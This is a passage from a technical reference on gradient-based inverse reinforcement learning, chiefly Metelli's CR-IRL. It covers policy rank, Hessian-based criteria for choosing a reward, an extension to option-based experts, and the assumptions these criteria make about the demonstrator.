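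Step 5 replaces a Q-function with its advantage function, which is a shaped form of the original reward and so fits the same behaviour. Computing it requires only the Q-function and the policy. Metelli also gives a way to recover the reward that generates the Q-function, by subtracting γ times the expected Q-value of the next state and action, but this requires the transition probabilities.

For continuous states and actions, CR-IRL runs the same steps on the visited pairs. It then fills in other pairs by averaging over their nearest visited neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight.

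In step 4, rounding and sampling error leave few singular values at exactly zero, so someone has to choose a threshold below which a value counts as zero. Metelli plotted the singular values for the Taxi problem, in which a driver on a 5-by-5 grid picks up a passenger and drops them off. A clear gap separated the zero values from the rest when the expert's policy had no added noise, but the values tapered off smoothly when the policy chose actions at random a tenth of the time. With no clear gap, the number of features depends more on the chosen threshold.

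Step 1 can also exclude the true reward. Metelli points out that the policy that best fits the demonstrations isn't necessarily the one with the highest return in its class. When it isn't, the true reward's gradient at that policy can be non-zero, and the reward then fails the test. Metelli expects an imperfect policy class to have a limited effect, because the fitted policy is used only to build features, though he accepts that a very poor class could ruin the method. But on the line, one slip in ten was enough to exclude (0, 0, 1), even though the class contained the policy that always goes right.

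### Policy rank

The number of rewards that survive depends on how many independent equations the policy supplies. Metelli calls this number the policy rank. To compute it, write the derivative of π with respect to each parameter as a vector with one entry per state-action pair. The policy rank is the dimension of the space that these k vectors span. For a problem with |S| states and |A| actions, it satisfies

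rank(π) ≤ min{k, |S||A| − |S|}.

The first limit holds because k vectors cannot span more than k dimensions. The second holds because the entries of each derivative vector sum to zero within every state, which removes |S| dimensions.

The space of Q-functions has |S||A| dimensions, so the compatible ones form a subspace of at least max{|S||A| − k, |S|} dimensions. Metelli concludes that even the most flexible policy class cannot determine a unique reward, and that using more than |S||A| − |S| parameters is pointless.

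A richer class leaves fewer rewards because it gives the expert more ways to deviate, none of which can be allowed to offer a first-order gain. Suppose a smaller class is made by tying together parameters that are separate in a larger one. A reward with a zero gradient in the larger class also has a zero gradient in the smaller one, but the reverse need not hold. On the line, the single parameter p left a two-dimensional set of state rewards. If each state instead has its own probability of going right, with all of them still at 0.9, going left and going right must be equally good in every state. All three states must then have the same value, so only constant rewards remain.

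Metelli sees a trade-off in the number of policy parameters. With many parameters, the reward has to account for every detail of the behaviour, which risks overfitting. A simpler policy encourages generalisation but leaves more rewards to choose from, so the result depends more on the final selection criterion.

Rank can differ between policies in the same class. In the Taxi problem, the policy had 240 parameters but a rank of 195, or 185 with random moves, because some parameters had no effect. If the state records the taxi's square, the passenger's position and the destination, there are 25·5·4 = 500 states. With six actions, a fully flexible policy could reach a rank of 2,500. The Taxi policy's rank was less than a tenth of that, so CR-IRL still had many rewards to choose from.

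### What remains when the policy class is fully flexible

The bound suggests that a fully flexible policy leaves |S| dimensions of choice in the reward, but none of them distinguishes between actions. The following derivation is original to this reference and uses only the published formulas.

Give every state-action pair its own parameter θ(s, a), and let π(a|s) be proportional to exp θ(s, a). This is the softmax policy, and for finite parameters it gives every action a positive probability. Its gradient, which *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) derives, is

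∂J/∂θ(s, a) = d(s)·π(a|s)·A(s, a).

In every state the expert visits, d(s) and π(a|s) are both positive, so a zero gradient requires A(s, a) = 0 for every action, which means Q(s, a) = V(s). The remaining Q-features therefore depend only on the state. If the expert visits every state, there are |S| independent ones, which is Metelli's minimum. Step 5 subtracts each feature's average over actions, which here is V(s), so every feature becomes V(s) − V(s) = 0 and CR-IRL has no reward left to select.

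The alternative that uses the transition probabilities doesn't help, because it gives rewards of the form V(s) − γE[V(s′)]. These are nonzero shaped versions of the zero reward, so every policy is optimal under them. More generally, step 5 removes exactly the functions that depend only on the state. If the expert visits every state-action pair, the reward features therefore span |S||A| − |S| − rank(π) dimensions, which falls to zero as the rank approaches its upper limit.

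The smallest example has a single state, one decision and two actions, which the expert takes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The average reward is 0.9·r1 + 0.1·r2, so the first action's advantage is 0.1·(r1 − r2) and the derivative with respect to its parameter is

0.9·0.1·(r1 − r2) = 0.09·(r1 − r2).

This is zero only if r1 = r2. An observer who sees an expert choose one action nine times as often as the other would normally infer a preference, but the condition holds only if the expert is indifferent between the two. Likewise, any expert who mixes actions is optimal only if indifferent between them.

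If the probability of the first action is 0.999, the factor falls from 0.09 to about 0.001. As the policy approaches certainty, the gradient approaches zero whatever the rewards are, because changing the parameters hardly changes the policy. The condition was too strict for a noisy expert, but for a consistent one it excludes almost no rewards, and the result depends on how small a gradient the software treats as zero.

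CR-IRL avoids the collapse when its policy class is restricted so that one parameter controls behaviour in many states. Gains in some states can then offset losses in others. Under the reward (0, 1, 0.67) on the line, the expert would gain by going right more often in states 1 and 2 and left more often in state 3. A single p cannot do both, and at p = 0.9 the two effects cancel. An agent trained on this reward that could choose separately in each state would alternate between states 2 and 3, whereas the expert mostly goes right. A reward that remains a candidate because the policy class is narrow may therefore make the expert optimal only within that class.

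The choice of state-action pairs also matters, since CR-IRL computes features only for those the expert visited. Suppose the expert takes one action in each visited state and the fitted policy gives it a probability of 1. The policy average is then the Q-value of that action, and subtracting it leaves zero at every visited pair. Any preference for the expert's actions must come from the values assigned to unvisited pairs. Metelli suggests giving these a large negative reward when the states and actions are known. This makes sense if the expert avoided those actions because they were bad, but the demonstrations contain no evidence of how bad they were.

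### Maxima, minima and saddle points

The first-order condition is linear in the reward, so if a reward satisfies it, so does its negative. A policy at a local maximum of the return under one reward is at a local minimum under the other, and the gradient is zero in both cases. Optimality distinguishes between the two rewards because its inequalities reverse when the reward's sign does.

Both cases appear on the segment that gradient IRL leaves. At one end, (0, 0.60, 0.40), p = 0.9 gives the highest return of any p. The reward at the other end, (0.75, 0, 0.25), is the negative of the first, up to scaling and an added constant. There p = 0.9 gives the lowest return, and an agent that always goes left earns almost three times as much. Under gradient IRL, both ends explain the expert equally well.

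With two or more parameters, the return can also have saddle points, where it falls in some directions and rises in others. For example, suppose the expert works on two separate lines, with a different p for each. If a reward puts the first p at a maximum of the return and the second at a minimum, the gradient is still zero, although the expert could do better by changing the second p in either direction.

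Even a local maximum can be a poor policy. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, describe an agent that moves between a left and a right state. Staying on the left costs 1 per period, staying on the right costs nothing, and each move costs 2. The agent chooses right with the same probability θ in both states. If it starts on the left with γ = 0.9, always choosing left has a total discounted cost of 10. Raising θ increases the cost to a peak of 13.3 at about θ = 0.35, which is the worst policy in the class even though the gradient there is zero. The cost then falls to 2 at θ = 1, where the agent always chooses right. An agent at θ = 0 therefore has no small change worth making, although a large one would cut its cost by four fifths. Second derivatives can rule out the peak as an optimum, but no local test at θ = 0 can show that θ = 1 is better.

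## Choosing the reward with the sharpest peak at the expert's policy

The third phase of CR-IRL uses second derivatives to discard rewards that put the expert at a minimum or a saddle point, and to rank the rest. Among the rewards with a zero gradient at the expert's policy, it searches for the one under which a small change to the expert's parameters loses the most return. Metelli's thesis gives three versions of this rule, which differ in how they weigh losses in different directions and in how much computation they need.

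### The policy Hessian

The policy Hessian H is the k-by-k matrix of second derivatives of the expected return J with respect to the k policy parameters. When the gradient is zero, a small change δ to the parameters changes the return by about ½·δᵀHδ, so H determines how much each small deviation lowers the return.

To derive it, write J as the sum over all trajectories τ of p(τ)·R(τ), where p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the policy and R(τ) is its discounted reward. Differentiating twice, and expressing the derivatives of p through those of log p, gives

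H = E[ (∇log p(τ) ∇log p(τ)ᵀ + ∇²log p(τ)) · R(τ) ].

A trajectory's probability is a product of action and transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on θ, so the transition terms drop out of the derivatives of log p, and ∇log p(τ) is the sum of ∇log π over the trajectory's steps. An observer can therefore estimate H by averaging over the expert's recorded trajectories, without a model of the environment. Metelli's estimator also subtracts a constant, called a baseline, from every trajectory's reward. This doesn't change the expected value of the estimate, because the matrix in brackets averages to zero, but a well-chosen baseline makes the estimate less noisy.

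The reward appears only once in the formula, as a factor. If the reward is a weighted sum of features ψ₁, …, ψₚ with weights ω₁, …, ωₚ, the Hessian is the same weighted sum of the features' Hessians:

H(ω) = ω₁H₁ + ω₂H₂ + … + ωₚHₚ.

The observer estimates one matrix per feature and can compute the curvature under any candidate reward by adding matrices. Metelli points out that requiring a linear reward, normally a restriction, excludes no candidates here because the features span the whole space of candidates that CR-IRL has constructed.

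On the three-state line, where the expert goes right with probability p = 0.9 in every state, there is only one parameter and the Hessian is a single number. It is approximately

d²J/dp² = 20.3·R1 − 10.3·R2 − 10.0·R3.

Gradient inverse reinforcement learning could not choose between the rewards on the segment from (0.75, 0, 0.25) to (0, 0.60, 0.40), because they all satisfy the first-order condition. The second derivative is +12.7 at the first end, 0 at the constant reward (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and −10.2 at the second end. Choosing the sharpest peak therefore selects (0, 0.60, 0.40) and rules out both the reward that puts the expert at a minimum and the uninformative constant reward. The selected reward still describes an agent that prefers the middle state, because the curvature criterion can only choose among rewards that satisfy the first-order condition.

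### Protecting the flattest direction or adding up the curvature

With several parameters, the return can fall steeply in one direction and hardly at all in another. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. If all the eigenvalues are negative, H is negative definite and the expert's policy is a strict local maximum. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is then closest to zero and is the curvature in the flattest direction.

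Metelli's first version, the maximum eigenvalue criterion, makes this flattest direction as steep as possible:

minimise λmax(H(ω)), subject to λmax(H(ω)) ≤ −ε and ‖ω‖ ≤ 1.

The user can require a strict maximum by setting ε ≥ 0 to a small positive number. The limit on the length of ω normalises the weights, which is necessary because curvature grows in proportion to them.

Every local optimum of this problem is also a global optimum, because λmax is convex in the weights. For any fixed direction x of length 1, the curvature xᵀH(ω)x is linear in the weights, and λmax is the maximum of these linear functions over all such x. The problem is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem whose constraints limit the eigenvalues of a matrix. However, Metelli describes the computational effort as enormous even for a few policy parameters.

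Parameters that don't affect the return cause a more basic difficulty. If a change to the parameters leaves the policy unchanged, the curvature in that direction is zero under every reward, so the largest eigenvalue can never be negative. If ε is above zero, no reward satisfies the constraint, and if ε is zero, every reward that satisfies it gets the same score. Metelli reports that this happens quite often. He didn't use the eigenvalue criterion for the Taxi policy because its rank is lower than its number of parameters.

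His second version replaces the largest eigenvalue with the trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix and also the sum of its eigenvalues:

minimise tr(H(ω)), subject to λmax(H(ω)) ≤ −ε and ‖ω‖ ≤ 1.

Useless parameters only add zeros to this sum, so they do no harm if ε is zero. The objective is linear in the weights, but the constraint is still necessary. Without it, a reward with eigenvalues −10 and +3 (trace −7) would be chosen over one with eigenvalues −2 and −2 (trace −4), although the expert could improve on their policy under the first reward by moving in the direction with the positive eigenvalue. Because of the constraint, the problem is still a semidefinite program. It is less demanding than the eigenvalue version, but solving it gets slower as the number of features grows.

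The two rules can give nearly opposite answers. Suppose an expert does two separate tasks, with one policy parameter for each. Feature 1 rewards the first task and has curvature −4 along the first parameter and 0 along the second. Feature 2 rewards the second task and has curvature 0 along the first parameter and −1 along the second.

| Rule | Weights (ω₁, ω₂) | Curvature along each parameter | Trace |
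|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | (0.24, 0.97) | −0.97, −0.97 | −1.94 |
| Trace | (0.97, 0.24) | −3.88, −0.24 | −4.12 |

The eigenvalue rule puts most of the weight on the second task, to increase the curvature where the return is flattest. The trace rule puts most of the weight on the first task, because each unit of weight adds four times as much curvature there. The expert's behaviour is equally consistent with both rewards.

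Metelli interprets this as a multi-objective problem in which each eigenvalue should be as negative as possible. A reward is Pareto optimal if no other allowed reward makes one eigenvalue more negative without making another less so. Finding all such rewards usually takes too much computation, so a standard shortcut is to minimise a weighted sum of the eigenvalues. The trace rule weights them all equally, which is a utilitarian choice, while the eigenvalue rule puts all the weight on the largest, which is an egalitarian one. The weighted sum is convex if the weights never increase from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, as is the case for both rules.

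Metelli's thesis concludes that both rules always return a Pareto-optimal reward. This is true of the trace rule, but it is guaranteed for the eigenvalue rule only if the solution is unique, because two rewards can tie in the flattest direction while one is steeper in every other direction.

### The trace heuristic

Metelli considers both semidefinite programs infeasible for almost all real-world problems. His third version, the trace heuristic, gets rid of the eigenvalue constraint by checking the features one at a time before combining them:

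1. Make the features orthonormal, meaning perpendicular to one another and of length 1.
2. Estimate the Hessian of each feature.
3. Discard every feature whose Hessian is indefinite, with both positive and negative eigenvalues.
4. Reverse the sign of every feature whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, which turns a minimum into a maximum.
5. Put the traces of the remaining Hessians in a vector tr and set ω = −tr/‖tr‖.

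After step 4, no remaining Hessian has a positive eigenvalue. Any combination with non-negative weights then has none either, by Weyl's inequality for symmetric matrices:

λmax(A + B) ≤ λmax(A) + λmax(B).

It holds because the curvature of A + B along any direction is the curvature of A plus that of B, and neither can exceed its own maximum. If both terms on the right are at most zero, so is the left-hand side. Metelli's thesis reaches the correct conclusion but prints the inequality the other way round, which would give only a lower bound and would not support the argument. The printed version fails for the two tasks above, where each feature's Hessian has a largest eigenvalue of 0 but their sum has a largest eigenvalue of −1.

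The formula in step 5 solves the simplified problem of minimising ω·tr subject to ‖ω‖ = 1. With a Lagrange multiplier α for the constraint, the function to differentiate is

ω·tr + α(‖ω‖² − 1).

Setting the Lagrangian's derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives trⱼ + 2αωⱼ = 0, so ωⱼ = −trⱼ/(2α). The weight vector must have length 1, so α = ±½‖tr‖. The positive root gives the minimum, ω = −tr/‖tr‖, where the combined trace is −‖tr‖. The remaining traces are all negative or zero, so the weights are all nonnegative, as the argument from Weyl's inequality requires.

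Each feature's weight is proportional to its own curvature, so it depends on how the feature is scaled. Multiplying one feature by 10 would make its trace, and therefore its weight relative to the others, 10 times as large. Its relative contribution to the reward would then be 100 times as large, although nothing about the expert had changed. Making the features orthonormal in step 1 prevents this and also ensures that the final reward has length 1.

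Most of the heuristic's computation is now in the preparation, which is done only once. Let |D| be the number of visited state-action pairs. According to Metelli, the total running time of CR-IRL grows as the larger of k²|D|², for the Hessians, and |D|³, for the singular value decomposition that makes the features orthonormal. With k = 240 parameters and 1,000 visited pairs, the first term is about 58 times the second.

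The heuristic is fast but not always optimal. Metelli acknowledges in the conference paper on CR-IRL that the best reward may need a feature that step 3 has discarded. The two tasks show how this can happen. If we replace features 1 and 2 with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, the new pair is still orthonormal and generates the same rewards. The sum has curvatures −2.83 and −0.71, but the difference has −2.83 and +0.71, so the heuristic discards it. The sum alone gives a trace of −3.54, while the best reward using both features has a trace of −4.12.

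With three such tasks, the combinations with weights (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3 are orthonormal and all indefinite. The heuristic would discard all three, even though their sum has a strict maximum at the expert's policy. The trace rule itself would return the same reward in any of these bases, but the heuristic's answer depends on the basis, and singular value decomposition chooses one without regard to curvature. Sampling error can make the heuristic discard more rewards by giving a near-zero eigenvalue the wrong sign.

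### The three versions on a two-dimensional control problem

Metelli compared the three versions on a linear-quadratic regulator with two state coordinates, a problem small enough that all three can be solved. The agent pushes each coordinate towards zero and receives a penalty that grows with the square of the coordinate's distance from zero and the square of the push. The expert's push is a linear function of the state plus a little random noise. The policy class has two parameters, k₁ and k₂, each of which sets how strongly the agent pushes back on one coordinate in response to that coordinate alone.

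In the first setting, the coordinates evolve independently, and the class contains the optimal controller, with both parameters at −0.618. In the second, each coordinate also moves the other by a tenth of its value. The optimal controller then bases each push on both coordinates, which no controller in the class can do. Fitting the class to 20 trajectories of 100 steps gave −0.690 for both parameters, compared with −0.621 for the corresponding entries of the optimal controller. The fitted values are probably larger in magnitude because the two coordinates tend to move together, so responding more strongly to one partly makes up for ignoring the other.

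| Setting | Version | Eigenvalues of the policy Hessian | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Largest eigenvalue | −13,400 and −13,400 | −26,800 |
| Independent | Trace | −27,200 and −6,660 | −34,000 |
| Independent | Trace heuristic | −15,800 and −7,790 | −23,600 |
| Coupled | Largest eigenvalue | −27,900 and −21,800 | −49,700 |
| Coupled | Trace | −294,000 and −1,580 | −296,000 |
| Coupled | Trace heuristic | −172,000 and −7,760 | −180,000 |

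The eigenvalue rule kept the two directions about equally steep in both settings. With coupled coordinates, the trace rule produced almost six times as much total curvature, but nearly all of it lay in one direction, and the other was 14 times flatter than under the eigenvalue rule. By the second-order approximation, changing the parameters by 0.01 lowers an agent's return by 1.4 or 1.1 units under the eigenvalue rule's reward, depending on the direction. Under the trace rule's reward, the same change lowers it by 14.7 units in the steep direction and only 0.08 in the flat one.

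The heuristic was meant to approximate the trace rule but did so only roughly. It reached about 70% of the trace rule's total curvature with independent coordinates and about 60% with coupled ones. In the independent setting, its trace was no better than that of the eigenvalue rule, which isn't designed to minimise the trace.

Metelli then trained agents on each reward with REINFORCE, an algorithm that follows estimates of the policy gradient. With independent coordinates, all three recovered rewards performed similarly. They brought the parameters close to their optimal values sooner than the original reward did, but the original reward eventually brought them closer. With coupled coordinates, the eigenvalue rule's reward brought the parameters closer to optimal than the original reward did, and did so faster. This fits the table, since an agent gets a strong signal about one combination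 of parameters and a weak signal about the other when one direction is nearly 200 times steeper than the other.

The curves of average return still almost overlapped in both settings, because the remaining errors in the parameters barely reduced the agent's return. The experiment supports using the eigenvalue rule when the problem is small and accurate parameters matter. It gives no reason to expect a higher return from the rule, and two parameters are too few to show how the versions compare on problems where only the heuristic is computationally feasible.

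### Curvature as a local margin

Metelli describes the second-order criterion as similar in spirit to the margin methods of Ng and Russell, Abbeel and Ng, and Ratliff and colleagues. For the eigenvalue rule, the similarity can be made exact. Among policies whose parameters lie at a small distance r from the expert's, the expert's lead over the policy in direction x is −½r²·xᵀHx, and its lead over the best of these policies is −½r²·λmax. Minimising the largest eigenvalue therefore maximises the expert's lead over the best of them. Abbeel and Ng maximise the same kind of lead over a list of policies found by a planner.

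Maximum margin planning is closer still to CR-IRL. It finds the smallest weights that give the expert a required lead over every rival policy. If the required lead is half the squared distance between the rival's parameters and the expert's, and all the rivals are close to the expert, the requirement becomes λmax(H) ≤ −1. Finding the smallest weights that satisfy this gives the same answer, up to scale, as minimising λmax(H) over weights of length 1. CR-IRL uses the policy's parameterisation where maximum margin planning uses a loss chosen by the designer.

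The trace rule is based on the expert's average lead over other policies at distance r, which is −½r²·tr(H)/k with all directions weighted equally. Like Ng and Russell's sum of gaps, this average lets large leads offset small ones, so the rule can choose a reward whose peak is almost flat in some direction.

The two approaches suit different kinds of expert. Ng and Russell assume an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. This policy is on the boundary of the set of possible policies, where a deviation can reduce return in direct proportion to its size. On the three-state line with reward (0, 0, 1), if an expert who always goes right starts to slip 1% of the time, return falls by about 0.097. The second-order criterion is designed for a policy in the interior, where the gradient is zero and a deviation reduces return in proportion to its square. Under the reward (0, 1, 0.67),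 which puts a maximum at p = 0.9, changing p by 0.01 reduces return by only about 0.0008. Even under the reward with the sharpest peak, therefore, very small deviations reduce return very little.

The criterion also compares the expert's policy only with nearby policies, so it cannot rule out a better policy far away, as in Bhandari and Russo's two-state example. A margin over whole policies can reveal such a policy if the planner finds it.

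### Policies built from temporally extended actions

People often organise a long task into stages, such as crossing a room and then going through a door. The options framework represents each stage as an option, an action that lasts for several steps. An option consists of the states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. A higher-level policy chooses the next option whenever one stops. *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang, Lee and Hwang, 2019) extends CR-IRL to experts who act through options. The method takes the options as given and does not discover them in the demonstrations.

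The expert now has two sets of parameters, one for the policies inside the options and one for the stopping probabilities. An optimal expert should gain nothing from a small change to either, so the method requires both gradients to be zero. This narrows the set of candidate rewards, since a reward must also be consistent with when the expert switches from one option to the next. The features depend on the option as well as on the state and action, so each option has its own reward function, and the same action in the same state can be right under one option and wrong under another.

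Each feature has two Hessians, one for each set of parameters. Hwang and colleagues use the trace heuristic for both and collect the traces in two vectors, tr₁ and tr₂. No single set of weights is usually best for both, so they minimise a weighted sum. Because one vector can be much larger than the other, they divide each by its length first:

ω = −(1/√2)·(tr₁/‖tr₁‖ + tr₂/‖tr₂‖).

The factor 1/√2 gives weights of length 1 only when the two vectors are perpendicular, but the overall scale doesn't affect which policy is best. The relative weights do affect it, and Hwang and colleagues warn that the return may be more sensitive to one set of parameters than to the other.

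The procedure can mistake a point that isn't a maximum for one, because it tests each set of parameters while holding the other fixed. Suppose there is one parameter of each kind, and the return has a second derivative of −1 with respect to each and a mixed derivative of 2. Both tests indicate a maximum, but the full matrix has eigenvalues of −3 and +1, so the expert could increase the return by changing both parameters together. The published algorithm also doesn't specify what to do with a feature whose two Hessians have opposite signs, where reversing the feature would correct the sign of one but make the other wrong.

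Hwang and colleagues first tested the method on a grid of four connected rooms. The agent starts at a random point in the upper left room and must reach a goal in the corner of the lower right one. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a third of the moves fail and are replaced by random ones. The options came from an existing discovery algorithm, and the expert's data consisted of 50 demonstrations. To compare the result with ordinary methods, they averaged the option rewards into a single reward, weighting each by how likely the expert was to be using that option. Over 20 repetitions, an agent trained on this reward reached the optimal policy faster than agents trained on the original reward or on one recovered by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which favours the most random behaviour that fits the data.

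They then moved the goal to random places within the lower right room and trained agents on a mixture of the original reward and the recovered one. Of the mixtures they tried, the one that gave the recovered reward a weight of 0.8 worked best, while the maximum entropy reward had no effect on learning. This is a fairly easy test of transfer, because the goal stayed in the same room, which left most of the route unchanged, and the original reward in the mixture still indicated where the new goal was. The recovered reward helped guide agents along a familiar route, but the experiment doesn't show how an agent would do with that reward alone.

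The second test was Car on the Hill, in which an underpowered car must build up speed in a valley before it can climb out. The researchers defined two options by hand, one for gaining speed and one for driving to the top, and used 20 demonstrations of each. With a noiseless expert, a learning algorithm called fitted Q-iteration found the optimal policy after one iteration on the recovered reward. When the expert sometimes acted at random, behavioural cloning got worse and some of its cars never finished, but the recovered reward still led to good policies.

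The options are hard to credit for this result, because CR-IRL without options had already matched a noiseless expert's return after one iteration on the same task and had also coped well with noise. Hwang and colleagues claim better robustness than methods without a hierarchy, but for this experiment they discuss only comparisons with behavioural cloning and the original reward. Determining what the second Hessian contributes would require a direct comparison with CR-IRL on a task where the right action depends on the stage.

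## What a criterion based on steepness assumes about the expert

In the conference paper on CR-IRL, Metelli says that the aim is to explain the motivations that guide the expert and to transfer them to new settings, and that replicating the behaviour would not be enough. For the reward with the sharpest peak to serve that aim, five things would have to be true:

1. The policy fitted to the demonstrations is an exact optimum for the expert's goal.
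2. That goal penalises small deviations steeply.
3. The distance between two sets of policy parameters is a sensible measure of how much the policies differ.
4. The limit on the size of the reward doesn't favour one kind of goal over another.
5. The shape of the return close to the expert's policy is enough to choose a reward for decisions further away.

Metelli doesn't set the argument out in this form, and a more modest aim would need fewer of these premises.

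### An expert at an exact optimum

IRL papers usually treat optimal and suboptimal experts separately. Metelli argues that CR-IRL does not need this distinction, because an expert can appear suboptimal only relative to a fixed set of candidate rewards. CR-IRL constructs its own set, which always includes rewards that make the fitted policy optimal.

This shows that some reward fits the expert's mistakes, but not that the expert was pursuing it. Methods with a fixed set of candidate rewards at least fail visibly when the expert errs. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that maximum margin planning has trouble when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They say this happens quite often, for instance because the expert is imperfect or the planner omits part of what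 the expert was responding to.

In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, for example, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) added noise to the actions of an optimal controller for hovering a simulated helicopter, and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. Maximum margin planning learned a poor controller from these flights, because no cost function had an optimal trajectory that matched the features of the noisy ones. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's method, which allows for some randomness, produced a controller that did at least as well as the demonstrations under the original cost.

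CR-IRL can always construct a reward that fits, so there would be no such sign of trouble. The expert's mistakes instead affect the agents trained on the reward. Metelli varied the number of Taxi demonstrations between about 10 and 1,000, which made little difference to CR-IRL when the expert was noiseless. When the expert acted at random a tenth of the time, more demonstrations could make CR-IRL's result worse, whereas behavioural cloning generally improved. Metelli attributes this to larger samples containing more mistakes, which the recovered reward doesn't penalise. The treatment of unvisited state-action pairs probably contributed. In these experiments they received the lowest reward found among the visited pairs, so a mistaken action no longer received that reward automatically once the expert had taken it.

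Other methods relax the premise. Ramponi and colleagues infer the reward from an agent that is still learning. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only that the behaviour be explained by a reward close to the expert's true one, so the expert can be slightly mistaken about the objective. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the expert would, apart from the usual estimation error. This result assumes that the expert is soft-optimal, so that the randomness in its behaviour carries information about the reward.

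### How strongly the expert prefers the demonstrated actions

If the expert is optimal, we know where the return peaks but not how sharply. A driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane may believe that the edge is deadly, or may find the middle slightly more comfortable, and the demonstrations would be the same. A criterion that picks the sharpest peak assumes something closer to the first explanation. Margin methods make a similar assumption. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as treating the demonstration as a clear winner that must beat every alternative by a fixed margin.

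The main alternative is to infer the strength of a preference from how often the expert departs from it. In the 2008 model of Ziebart and colleagues, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and the expert chooses better ones exponentially more often. The 2010 version extends the idea to environments with random transitions, where the expert can't know in advance how each action will turn out. With a temperature λ, the probability of action a in state s is then proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q includes the bonus for randomness that a soft-optimal expert receives. Taking logarithms gives

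Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = λ·log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ).

If there is only one decision, Q is the reward. When an expert takes the first of two actions 60% of the time, that action's reward is 0.41λ higher than the other's. The difference is 2.2λ at 90% and 6.9λ at 99.9%. By contrast, under a fully flexible policy class, the first-order condition required the two rewards to be equal in all three cases.

When the expert makes many decisions, its behaviour determines the reward up to potential-based shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to very general state and action spaces. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the ambiguity back to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on discrete choice in econometrics.

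The two accounts give different explanations for the expert on the three-state line who goes right nine times out of ten. Among rewards that depend only on the state, the curvature criterion selected (0, 0.60, 0.40), under which the expert's moves to the left are intended. If rewards can also depend on the action, the soft-optimal account offers a simpler explanation, in which every left move is worth 2.2λ less than a right move, so an agent that maximises this reward always goes right.

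Some evidence suggests that treating deviations as noise predicts people better. Ziebart and colleagues fitted several models to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using location data from more than 100,000 miles of driving, and tested them on 7,403 other trips. On average, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route. The gains are modest, and the test covered only route prediction, so it doesn't establish that the recovered rewards were the drivers' own.

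Frequencies also don't help when the expert never deviates. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a deterministic expert reveals which action is best but not by how much. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* excludes such experts from its framework for this reason. A steepness criterion still selects a reward function for them, but the choice comes from the criterion and the data can't confirm it.

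Deviations can also occur at a rate unrelated to how much reward they lose. Metelli's noisy Taxi expert picks one of six actions at random a tenth of the time, so a wasted move, which loses 1 point, is as likely as an illegal drop-off, which loses a further 10. If the expert is otherwise nearly deterministic, it takes the best action 55 times as often as any particular wrong one. Under the formula above, every error is then 4.0λ worse than the best action. People also make errors of this kind. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that in unguided demonstrations, a person who handles one aspect of a task carelessly may not have been thinking about it. The paper therefore gives each feature its own level of reliability and asks for further demonstrations that focus on the neglected features.

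The inference also depends on whether the model assumes random choice among whole routes or among individual actions. Suppose three routes of equal value lead to the same place. One branches off at the start, while the other two share a road and separate later. If drivers choose at random among whole routes, each route has a probability of one third. If they choose at random at each junction, as in a Boltzmann model of individual actions, the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. Ziebart and colleagues use this example to criticise the action-level model. An observer who records 50%, 25% and 25% would infer no preference under the action-level model, but a preference of log 2, or about 0.69, for the first route under the route-level model.

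The criterion also assumes a temperature λ, which Cao and colleagues take as known in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for a soft-optimal expert, a wrong value only rescales the reward, as long as the rescaled reward stays within the allowed size. The error can matter more in practice. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most Bayesian methods require the designer to specify a rationality coefficient, the inverse of the temperature. Its experiments tested right and wrong values of the coefficient on experts ranging from random to optimal, and the effect of a wrong value depended on the size of the error and the amount of data.

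### The scale of the policy parameters

The Hessian measures how much return an agent loses per unit change in its policy parameters, so its value depends on the units of those parameters. If a parameter is an angle, switching from degrees to radians multiplies the curvature along it by about 3,283, although the policy and the reward do not change.

The following calculation, which is original to this reference, shows that such a change can reverse the choice of reward. Suppose two rewards of equal size, A and B, both have a maximum at the expert's policy. In the last two rows of the table, the first parameter is measured in a unit twice as large, which multiplies the curvature along it by four.

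| Parameters | Reward | Curvature along each parameter | Trace | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | −1, −4 | −5 | −1 |
| Original | B | −3, −1 | −4 | −1 |
| First parameter rescaled | A | −4, −4 | −8 | −4 |
| First parameter rescaled | B | −12, −1 | −13 | −1 |

The trace rule chooses A before the change and B after it. The eigenvalue rule starts with a tie and then chooses A.

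The part of the criterion that removes minima and saddle points doesn't have this problem. If a matrix M converts small changes in the new parameters into changes in the old ones, the Hessian H becomes MᵀHM, which has the same number of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues as H if M is invertible. This also holds for nonlinear changes of parameters, because the extra terms they add are multiples of the gradient, which is zero.

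A different measure of distance would make the ranking invariant too. The Fisher information matrix is

F = E[ ∇log π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s)ᵀ ],

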